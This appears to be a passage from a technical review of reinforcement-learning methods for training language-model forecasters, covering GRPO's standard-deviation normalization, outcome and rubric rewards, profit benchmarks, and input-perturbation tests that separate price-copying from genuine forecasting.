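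Retraining increased the loss of private information. Much of the additional loss came from investors who kept their old AI but retrained it on prices that other traders' AI had changed. Models trained to match prices could have a similar effect if people used them to trade, since those trades would reflect information already in the price.

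## Does training preserve what a scoring rule rewards?

A model can learn badly calibrated probabilities from a proper scoring rule if the training method changes the rewards before using them. Standard GRPO does this by dividing them by their standard deviation within each group. The division keeps updates similar in size, but the size of a reward matters in forecasting.

Suppose an event's true probability is 0.70, and a model answers 0.70 half of the time and 0.99 the other half. The Brier rewards for these answers are −0.09 and −0.0001 if the event occurs, and −0.49 and −0.98 if it doesn't. After GRPO subtracts the group average, the 0.99 answers get +0.045 if the event occurs and −0.245 if it doesn't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, that averages −0.042, so the model correctly learns to avoid answering 0.99.

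Dividing by the standard deviation turns those two numbers into +1 and −1. The 0.99 answers now average 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 = +0.4, so the model learns to give them more often. They are closer to the outcome 70% of the time, and the division removes the extra penalty for being far off in the other 30%.

### The shifted target

The division also changes the earlier GRPO example, where the true probability is 0.60. The table shows the average push on each forecast. Only the signs and the order matter, because the division changes the scale.

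| Forecast | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | −0.015 | −0.35 |
| 0.50 | +0.015 | −0.02 |
| 0.70 | +0.015 | +0.23 |
| 0.80 | −0.015 | +0.15 |

Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that the model is really training toward. For a yes/no question, let σ₁ be the standard deviation of the group's rewards if the event occurs, and σ₀ the standard deviation if it doesn't. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the shifted target is:

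(p*/σ₁) / (p*/σ₁ + (1 − p*)/σ₀)

In the table's example, σ₁ is 0.127 and σ₀ is 0.190, so the target is 0.69 instead of 0.60. The target is correct only when the two standard deviations are equal.

They become unequal even if the model has already found the right answer. Suppose the true probability is 0.70 and all the sampled forecasts are close to 0.70. If the event occurs, the Brier reward is −(1 − p)², which changes at a rate of 2 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.6 as the forecast changes. If it doesn't occur, the reward is −p², which changes at a rate of 2 × 0.70 = 1.4. The standard deviations are in the same proportion, so the target is:

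(0.70/0.6) / (0.70/0.6 + 0.30/1.4) = 0.49/0.58 ≈ 0.845

If the forecasts then gather around 0.845, the target moves to 0.927, and after that to 0.967. Each new target's odds are the current odds multiplied by the true odds of 7 to 3, so the forecasts keep moving toward 1. If the true probability were below 0.50, they would move toward 0.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this. The five rules compared earlier differ only in a positive weight, which multiplies both rates of change and cancels out of the formula. With tightly clustered forecasts, the log score also gives a target of 0.845.

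The formula gives the direction of a single update for a large group of answers based on the same evidence, and it doesn't show how a whole training run will turn out. If the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two standard deviations are equal and the target is correct. The problem therefore grows as the model's answers converge. The target can also be too cautious for a while. For example, it is 0.50 if the forecasts cluster around 0.30 when the true probability is 0.70. On questions with more than two options, the division can also flatten the probabilities or move probability from one option to another.

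### Experiments with and without the division

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, first tested GRPO on artificial data. They sorted 10,000 questions into 20 categories, gave each category a hidden probability, and used it to draw the outcomes at random. A very simple model chose a forecast between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category, with the log score as its reward.

With standard GRPO, the model learned to answer 0.99 whenever the true probability was above 0.50 and 0.01 whenever it was below. Its calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 for the model trained without the division. Both models were right 75% of the time when their forecasts were counted as yes-or-no predictions, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

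The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on real biology experiments to predict the probability that reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of activity in other genes. The calibration error was 0.292 when GRPO divided by the group's standard deviation and 0.036 when it didn't. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward and doesn't use the group's standard deviation, had an error of 0.038. The 0.292 probably overstates the damage in practice, because that model's validation reward started falling early in training. A developer would normally have stopped then, but the researchers tested it at the same late point as the others.

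Turtel and colleagues found similar overconfidence on Polymarket questions. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of their model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability range, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9% were in those two tenths. These figures don't measure calibration, because some events are almost certain or almost impossible. But in one case the model generated reasoning that a probability was "extremely low, almost zero" and then output 0.000, which a good forecaster wouldn't do.

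Even without the division, some of the model's answers switched between English and Chinese or broke down into gibberish. When the researchers trained on their larger set of questions, they added penalties for foreign text, gibberish and missing explanations. These problems became less common, and 13.1% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

Ye and colleagues ran the most direct test on real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air four times, using the Brier score or the log score as the reward, each with and without the division. The table shows the multi-class Brier scores on 3,188 forecasts.

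| Reward | Division | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Invalid forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | −2.005 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | −1.515 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | −2.127 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | −1.542 | 13 |

The untrained model scored 0.731 on the same events, so training with the division made the forecasts worse. Invalid forecasts, which got the worst possible score, account for about half of the gap between the two Brier-trained models. The log-trained pair provides clearer evidence, because both models gave few invalid forecasts and the gap was just as large.

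The division hardly changed how often the model's top-ranked option was correct, and the differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant (p = 0.099 and 0.114). It mainly harmed calibration rather than discrimination, as the theory predicts.

Dropping the division is an easy fix, but the division may not explain every failure of outcome training. Levy also used it when training models on outcomes, and those models ended up answering 50% to every question, the opposite of overconfidence.

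### Replacing one outcome with many

Noise remains after a developer removes the division, but it averages out over many questions. The division, by contrast, biases the average update however many questions there are. Averaging out the noise improves the reasoning only to the extent that better reasoning leads to better forecasts.

*Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting* (Singh, Reddy and Chopra, 2026) tried to address both the noise and the reasoning. Its model forecasts whether the team with the ball will win an American football game in progress. Training failed when the model was rewarded based on each game's result. The results were too noisy, and the updates made the model's reasoning incoherent. Outcome rewards worked in the experiments described earlier, so football may be a particularly hard case, because all the plays in a game share one result and thousands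 of plays may contain only a few dozen independent outcomes.

The researchers replaced the result with the win rate in similar past situations. If teams in a similar position won 640 of 1,000 earlier games, the model's reward is −(p − 0.64)², whoever wins this game. If the true probability is 0.64, a single result is typically off by 0.48, while a win rate from 1,000 independent games is off by about 0.015.

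This reward stays proper only if "similar" cases match on everything relevant in the model's evidence. Suppose strong teams in this position win 74% of the time and weak teams 54%, but the past win rate combines them into 64%. A model that recognizes a strong team and correctly answers 0.74 loses 0.01 compared with answering 0.64. As with a market price, the model can't learn to do better than its target.

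To protect the reasoning, Singh and colleagues either had the model answer without reasoning or used a gradient mask. With the mask, the model still writes out its reasoning, but training changes only how it produces the final forecast. The forecasts continued to follow from the reasoning, which they did not under ordinary training, but the mask also keeps training from directly improving the reasoning. For a model that searches for evidence, masking everything except the final answer would also leave the search untrained.

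The directly answering 7-billion-parameter model matched the betting market's calibration and was better calibrated than a much stronger model with no forecasting training. However, its Brier score was only equal to those of the stronger model and a simple statistical table. The market remained slightly more accurate, which the researchers attribute to live game information that their model didn't have. The method seems useful where there are thousands of comparable cases, but a table may do just as well there. A developer would struggle to find enough similar cases for a question such as whether a particular minister will resign.

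### Grading the reasoning

Another approach is to grade the research and reasoning directly. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) first checked 150 forecasts by advanced AI systems on 30 live Polymarket questions. Forecasts with reasoning errors were correct about as often as those without.

The researchers conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. But the same result could mean that the errors they looked for don't matter much for accuracy, in which case penalizing them wouldn't help. Thirty questions are too few to tell which explanation is right.

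Their model works in stages, each pursuing one line of research and ending with a summary of its current probabilities, the reasons and evidence for them, and what to look for next. The next stage starts from that summary, without the original search results. Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage without being told the outcome. It grades search, evidence, inference, probability and the quality of the summary on three criteria each, and each criterion is worth up to 2 points. A stage that earns 22 of the 30 points gets a reward of 22/30 = 0.73, and one with a serious fault, such as an invented fact, gets −1.

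The rubric replaces the outcome reward entirely, so the model can train on questions before they resolve. The probability part checks whether the options rated most likely have the best evidence, whether the numbers have a sensible basis, and whether changes are in proportion to new evidence. A model that has found nothing important can earn full marks for keeping its forecast unchanged.

Chai and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on examples of this way of working, then trained it with rubric rewards on 680 questions. The table shows Brier scores on two sets of live questions.

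| Forecaster | ForecastBench (229 questions) | Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without summaries | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Untrained, with summaries | – | 0.193 |
| Trained on examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Examples, then rubric rewards with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Examples, then rubric rewards with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| GPT-5.5, without summaries | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

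The PPO model had the best Brier score of any AI system in the comparison on both sets. All 26 of its Polymarket forecasts with more than 90% confidence were correct. But on Polymarket, most of the improvement came from the summaries and the examples, before the rubric rewards.

The benefit also depended on how the researchers used the rubric. When they trained a model that didn't write summaries and used the rubric to grade its whole answer at once, PPO made its Polymarket forecasts worse, while GRPO improved them. They didn't train a version of the same system on outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the rubric is a better reward than the Brier score.

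Some of the improvement may also have come from market prices. The models could search the web, and the rubric accepts a market price as a basis for a forecast. One forecasting question was whether a character in a television episode would say "leprechaun". The GRPO model began at 0.04, then found that a main character was half-leprechaun and that "yes" had a high price on Polymarket, and raised its forecast to 0.94. The change was sensible and turned out to be right, but a model trained this way could learn to look up the crowd's forecast.

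### What these additions cost

A rubric isn't a proper scoring rule. If the true probability is 0.60, a judge who doesn't know this may find good arguments for both 0.55 and 0.70 and give both forecasts the same grade. Training on those grades then doesn't favor the more accurate forecast.

Chai and colleagues prove that an ideal rubric would avoid this problem by grading each stage on how much it changed the model's expected final reward. A search that raised that expectation from −0.24 to −0.15 would get a grade of 0.09. Training on these grades would give the same average update as training on the final reward, with less noise. An imperfect rubric can still improve on training on the final reward if its errors do less harm than the noise it removes. The researchers didn't measure whether their rubric meets this condition, which would require checking its grades against many outcomes.

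A developer can keep the Brier score and add a bonus for good reasoning. For a given argument, this leaves the best forecast unchanged as long as the bonus doesn't depend on the probability or the outcome. But the model may still choose an argument that leads to a worse forecast. Suppose a polished argument leads to a forecast of 0.70 and a plain one to the correct forecast of 0.60. The polished argument worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01, so a style bonus of 0.02 would teach the model to use it. Xu and colleagues also warn that a coherent written argument may not be the real basis for a model's answer.

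A bonus that depends on the forecast changes the best probability directly. If a cautious judge deducts 0.25 × (p − 0.50)² from the Brier reward, the best forecast for an event with a true probability of 0.90 is:

(0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50) / 1.25 = 0.82

Multiplying gains and losses by different amounts has a similar effect to GRPO's division. If a developer applied the multipliers from Trade-R1's reasoning check, 1.47 for gains and 1.03 for losses, to a Brier advantage over a price of 0.50, a forecast of 0.68 would earn the highest expected reward when the true probability was 0.60.

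Simple penalties for badly formatted answers are much safer. Ye and colleagues prove that these penalties don't change the best possible forecast if the model can meet the format requirements without giving up accuracy.

Ye and colleagues show that limiting the log score can also make it improper for very unlikely events. In their example, a probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome is scored as 0.001. If the true probability of an event is 0.0005, a model that answers 0 gets the same penalty as one that answers 0.0005 when the event occurs, and a slightly better score when it doesn't. The gain is only about 0.0005 per question, so this matters far less than the division. Limiting the forecast itself to between 0.001 and 0.999 removes the incentive to answer 0, because answers of 0 and 0.0005 then get the same score.

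### The same problems with profit and crowd matching

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within a group of sampled answers, which can make a profit reward favor losing trades. Suppose a contract costs 0.90 and the true probability is 0.80. Buying a share and holding it to resolution loses 0.10 on average, and selling one gains 0.10. If half of the sampled answers are to buy and half are to sell, buyers receive +1 after the division when the event occurs and −1 when it doesn't. Buying therefore averages 0.8 − 0.2 = +0.6, and the model learns to buy an overpriced contract because buying usually wins. The division removes the size of gains and losses from the reward, which is the main reason to train on profit.

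Crowd matching is less vulnerable because the target price is the same whether or not the event occurs. On a single question, the division changes the size of the push toward the price but not its direction. Across similar questions, the division can make the model learn the median price instead of the average. If two-thirds of the prices are 0.40 and one-third are 0.70, the average is 0.50, but tightly clustered forecasts would move toward 0.40. This shift toward the median does little harm when prices are spread evenly around their average.

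Resolution profit is also noisy because it depends on single outcomes. It can be even noisier than the Brier score, since a $1 bet at a price of 0.05 either gains $19 or loses $1. Crowd matching and resale profit are less affected by this noise.

None of the three rewards checks the model's reasoning. Trade-R1 trained a model on profit alone, and the model's reasoning got worse. Adding a rubric for reasoning could discourage unsupported arguments under any of these rewards, but it wouldn't correct a biased price or stop a model from exaggerating its forecasts to place larger bets.

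## How to tell what a trained forecaster has learned

A model may be profitable because it forecasts events well or because it has learned to predict other traders. Accurate forecasts may likewise come from weighing the evidence or from copying market prices. To find out, developers can compare the model's results with the market's, or change the model's inputs and measure how its forecasts respond.

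### How many bets a profit test needs

Profit is a weak test because luck swamps small advantages. Suppose a model buys contracts at prices near 0.50 and has an advantage of 0.02 per share. Each share gains or loses about 0.50, so the standard deviation of its profit is also about 0.50. After n independent bets, the 95% interval extends 1.96 × 0.50/√n on either side of the average profit. With an average of 0.02, it excludes zero when n is greater than:

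(1.96 × 0.50 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400

Even with 2,400 bets, the developer has only a 50% chance of detecting the advantage, because the measured average will fall below 0.02 about half of the time. An 80% chance takes about 4,900 bets. The developer will usually need more than that, because bets that depend on the same event provide less evidence than independent ones. A clear profit wouldn't prove that the forecasts are accurate, since exaggerated forecasts on the right side of the price also make money.

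### Six models trading real money

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days. Each model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money. For the last four weeks, the same models also traded on Polymarket, where they lost 1.1% on average. The paper reports an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% for those weeks. That is close to the 24.0% average loss over all 57 days, so the Kalshi and Polymarket figures may not cover the same period.

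The models were the same on both platforms, so the gap must come from what they traded and how. On Kalshi, the researchers limited them to 29 series of contracts, and weather made up 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions. On Polymarket, the models chose their own markets. Grok 4.1 Fast had the worst return on Kalshi and the best on Polymarket, where it made no trades. Making no trades would also have given the best return on Kalshi.

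The share of winning positions was no better a guide. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions but lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% and lost 0.09%. It also matters whether positions are independent. Grok 4.20's Kalshi account was up 15.5% in early February, then lost 9% in a few hours when several related positions settled together.

These returns mix profit from positions held to resolution with profit from positions sold early. The prompt allowed the models to bet on outcomes or trade price movements, and they closed between 51% and 83% of their positions early. Most of the models lost money on those early exits. A developer could separate the two by recording what each position sold early would have earned if held. A model that follows trends successfully should profit from selling early but not from holding to resolution.

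### When accuracy and returns disagree

Prophet Arena, the benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, ranks models by both accuracy and returns. The table shows results on 1,367 Kalshi events for six of its 24 forecasters, counting the market price as a forecaster. The return is the amount paid back per dollar bet, so 1 means breaking even.

| Forecaster | Brier score (95% interval) | Rank | Return (95% interval) | Rank |
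|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 (± 0.006) | 1 | 0.943 (± 0.042) | 6 |
| Market price | 0.187 (± 0.006) | 3 | 0.899 (± 0.043) | 10 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 (± 0.005) | 6 | 0.864 (± 0.052) | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 (± 0.018) | 10 | 0.982 (± 0.093) | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 (± 0.007) | 16 | 0.970 (± 0.104) | 2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 (± 0.018) | 24 | 0.884 (± 0.058) | 14 |

Some disagreement between accuracy and returns is expected, because a less accurate forecast can still earn more. But much of the disagreement is probably noise. DeepSeek-R1 was clearly the least accurate forecaster, yet the interval around its return overlaps with the one for Claude Opus 4.1, which had the highest return.

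### Scoring a model against the price

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) proposes a test without bets. Models submit sealed forecasts on Polymarket questions, and each model's score is the market's Brier score minus its own, so a model that repeats the market price scores zero. If the price is 0.60, the forecast is 0.80 and the event occurs, the model scores 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12.

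They then split this score into calibration and information, using a standard formula:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

In the earlier example of 100 questions, half resolve to yes, so the uncertainty is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. The forecaster who answers 0.80 and 0.20 has no calibration error. The yes rates in that forecaster's two groups are 0.30 above and 0.30 below the average, so discrimination is 0.30² = 0.09 and the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. The forecaster who answers 1 and 0 has the same discrimination but a calibration error of 0.20² = 0.04, so the Brier score is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.20.

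The uncertainty term is the same for the model and the market, so it cancels when the developer subtracts one score from the other. If the model trails the market in calibration, the developer may be able to fix this by adjusting its probabilities. If it trails in discrimination, the traders have information that the model lacks.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had no live results yet, so they simulated 350 forecasts by each of several artificial agents. Three agents based their forecasts on the true probability, and two used the market price with random errors added.

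| Simulated agent | Score relative to the market | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability, A | +0.0049 | 0.0653 | 0.0107 |
| True probability, B | +0.0041 | 0.0635 | 0.0123 |
| True probability, C | +0.0034 | 0.0587 | 0.0051 |
| Exact copy of the price | 0 | 0.0581 | 0.0079 |
| Price with errors, D | −0.0015 | 0.0585 | 0.0086 |
| Price with errors, E | −0.0077 | 0.0477 | 0.0063 |

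Copying a price inexactly lowers the score on average. An agent that is typically 0.05 away from the price it copies loses about 0.05² = 0.0025. The paper argues that low discrimination identifies such agents, but agent D's discrimination was slightly higher than the market's and almost the same as agent C's. None of the three positive scores was statistically significant either, so 350 forecasts were too few to tell these agents apart reliably.

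Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that about 350 forecasts give an 80% chance of detecting a score of 0.02 if the forecasts are typically 0.15 from the price. That is far fewer than for the profit test, but it assumes far larger mistakes by the market. Forecasts that far from the price score 0.02 only if the price is wrong by about 0.14. If the price is wrong by only 0.02 and the forecast is exactly right, the score averages 0.0004 with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The 95% interval then excludes zero only after about 9,600 forecasts, four times as many as for profit, although the score measures accuracy better than profit does.

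A score near zero is also ambiguous, because a forecaster that copies the market and an independent one that is equally accurate would both get it. Comparing the forecaster's errors with the market's can help distinguish the two. In the TimeSeek tests, where the models had no access to the price, Lee and colleagues found correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the size of each model's errors and the size of the market's. An exact copier would have a correlation of 1. A low correlation shows independence but not skill, and the model with the lowest correlation forecast poorly.

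Large disagreements with the market price are more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 differed from the price by more than 0.20 in 303 of its 750 forecasts. Among these, when the price was between 0.40 and 0.60, the outcome fell on Claude's side 80.9% of the time. When the price was below 0.10 or above 0.90, the outcome fell on Claude's side 19.8% of the time, and Claude's Brier score was much worse than the market's. But if those prices had been right, Claude's side would have won at most 10% of the time, so Claude probably had useful information about these markets too and moved too far from the price. The evidence is limited because many of these forecasts were about the same markets at different dates.

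### Changing the model's inputs

Behavioral tests change one input and measure how much the forecast moves. Most don't need outcomes, so a developer can run them on open questions and get results the same day. They also need fewer questions. If repeated forecasts on one question vary by about 0.08, the average change across 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.011.

The table shows the expected results for three kinds of model. A truth-tracker estimates the event's probability from all its evidence, including the price. A price-copier repeats the price, and a trend-follower predicts that recent price movements will continue.

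| Test | Truth-tracker | Price-copier | Trend-follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the price and its history | Slightly less accurate | Much less accurate | Loses its main signal |
| Raise the price and its history by 0.10 | Forecast rises by less than 0.10 | Forecast rises by 0.10 | Forecast rises by about 0.10 |
| Reverse the recent trend | Little change | No change | Forecast moves to the other side of the price |
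| Change the tone of the news but not the facts | Little change | No change | Forecast follows the tone if tone has moved prices |
| Use another market or period | Keeps most of its advantage | Matches the new prices but fails without them | Gains where prices trend and loses where they reverse |

A model that ignored its inputs would pass several of these tests, so the developer should also change a fact that matters, such as a vote count, and check that the forecast moves. The developer should run every test on the original model too, to see which behavior came from training. Researchers have run versions of some of these tests on language models, but mostly on general models or trading systems. Using them to compare forecasters trained with different rewards is a proposal.

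### Hiding the price

The developer asks each question twice with the same news, once with the price and once without, and blocks websites that quote market odds. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports a version of this test on 100 events. On average, models did best with both price and news, only slightly worse with the price alone, and worst with neither, so most of their accuracy seems to have come from the price.

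As in the earnings-call tests, a model can do worse than the price in its prompt. On one set of questions in *AIA Forecaster*, the best language model from an earlier study had a Brier score of 0.109 with access to the price, while the price alone scored 0.096. The AIA system scored 0.075 with the price, so it added information beyond the price.

A visible price can also hide a model's biases. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested 16 models on scenarios that either stated a probability or left the model to infer one. Every model repeated the stated probabilities exactly. When they had to infer a probability, 14 were too optimistic and two were too pessimistic.

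This test can't detect a model that learned to predict prices without being shown them, as Levy's models did. To detect one, the developer could use questions whose prices have a known error. In Le's data, Kalshi political contracts priced at 0.70 with a week to a month left should have been priced at about 0.82. A model that predicts the crowd's price would answer close to 0.70 on average, while one that predicts the outcome would answer closer to 0.82.

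### Shifting the price

To test how much a model's forecast depends on the price, the developer keeps the news fixed and shows the model two different prices, shifting the whole price history by the same amount so that the trend doesn't change. If the model forecasts 0.55 at a price of 0.40 and 0.65 at a price of 0.60, its forecast moved half as far as the price. Its response is therefore 0.5, compared with 1 for a model that copies the price.

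A truth-tracker should respond to a real price, because the price is evidence. The response should be larger in a busy market and smaller when the news is decisive. The developer can therefore repeat the test with a number that the prompt describes as random, which a truth-tracker should ignore. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a similar comparison to study anchoring, a number's pull on a later estimate. It measures the responses to informative and irrelevant numbers and subtracts one from the other.

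Language models often change their estimates in response to irrelevant numbers, known as anchors, as in the experiments reviewed in *Anchors in the Machine* (2025). Resisting an anchor doesn't necessarily show that a model's estimate is right. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that confident models can resist anchors even when they are wrong, while less confident models give way even when they are right. These studies concern anchoring in general, so shifting a market price to test a trained forecaster remains a proposal.

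### Reversing the trend

A developer can test whether a forecaster follows price trends by changing the price history it sees while keeping the current price and the news the same. For example, if the price rose from 0.40 to 0.50 over two weeks, the developer can replace that history with a fall from 0.60 to 0.50. A forecaster that follows trends might then lower its forecast from 0.55 to 0.45. The test works best when no news explains the original rise. If the price appears to fall after good news, even a forecaster that tries to estimate the true probability could reasonably suspect that traders know something that isn't in the news.

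*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published experiment, though it changed much more than the trend. It tested five trading systems built on GPT-4o at 300 past moments for ten large American stocks. The researchers altered or removed news, replaced price histories with averages or random movements, and changed technical and financial indicators. Depending on the system, 69% to 82% of predictions stayed the same, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the systems were recalling what had happened.

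That interpretation may be right, but the test lacks a baseline. A system that recommended buying 80% of the time at random would give the same answer twice in 68% of cases. The researchers also changed several kinds of input, so the results don't show how much any system relied on trends.

Two other studies suggest that language models do respond to price patterns. In *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (2026), a model's forecasts of the next orders on an exchange depended on patterns in past orders that had no predictive value. The model gave a lower probability to another buy order when there had been more buy orders before it. Developers should therefore check whether models bet against trends as well as whether they follow them. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put language models in experimental markets for an asset with a known value. In markets with bubbles, the models often extrapolated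 from past prices in their explanations and seldom started from an estimate of the asset's value. Explanations are easier to collect than the results of input tests, but less reliable.

### Changing the tone of the news

The developer gives the model versions of a story that differ in tone but not in facts, and compares the forecasts. One version might report that a bill "sailed through committee, 12 votes to 10", and another that it "barely survived, 12 votes to 10". *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) describes how to produce such versions in bulk by instructing a language model to make an article positive, negative or neutral while keeping every fact. Someone still has to check that the model kept the facts unchanged.

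*Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the framing of Chinese headlines changed how models from four developers judged a story's severity and how misleading it was. The models were judging news rather than making forecasts, so it is untested whether training on resale profit makes forecasts more sensitive to tone.

Some sensitivity to tone may be justified, because reporters who write optimistically about a bill's chances may know how legislators plan to vote, and a model trained on outcomes could learn to use that clue. The clearest sign of a problem would be if a model became more sensitive to tone during training without becoming more accurate on questions about events.

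### Testing on another market or period

The last test needs outcomes, but it can show whether a model has memorized its training period. Li and colleagues tested the same five trading systems on data from 2021, before GPT-4o's knowledge cutoff, and from late 2024, after it. The market rose by about 13% in both periods, but the systems' returns were between 50% and 72% lower in the later one. With only two periods, part of the drop could be due to which shares happened to rise.

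They also fine-tuned two small models on data about 30 large companies from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on questions from that period rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other. On unseen data, accuracy fell by about a fifth for both. Similarly, the gains that Trade-R1's profit-only model made on Chinese shares did not carry over to American ones.

Developers could test for trend-following by comparing a forecaster's trading results on sports and politics. Sports odds tend to trend before the game, while daily price changes in political markets tend, if anything, to reverse. A trend-follower should therefore profit, before costs, from reselling sports bets and lose money on political ones. Developers could test for copying with questions that have no market, because a copier would have no price to repeat.
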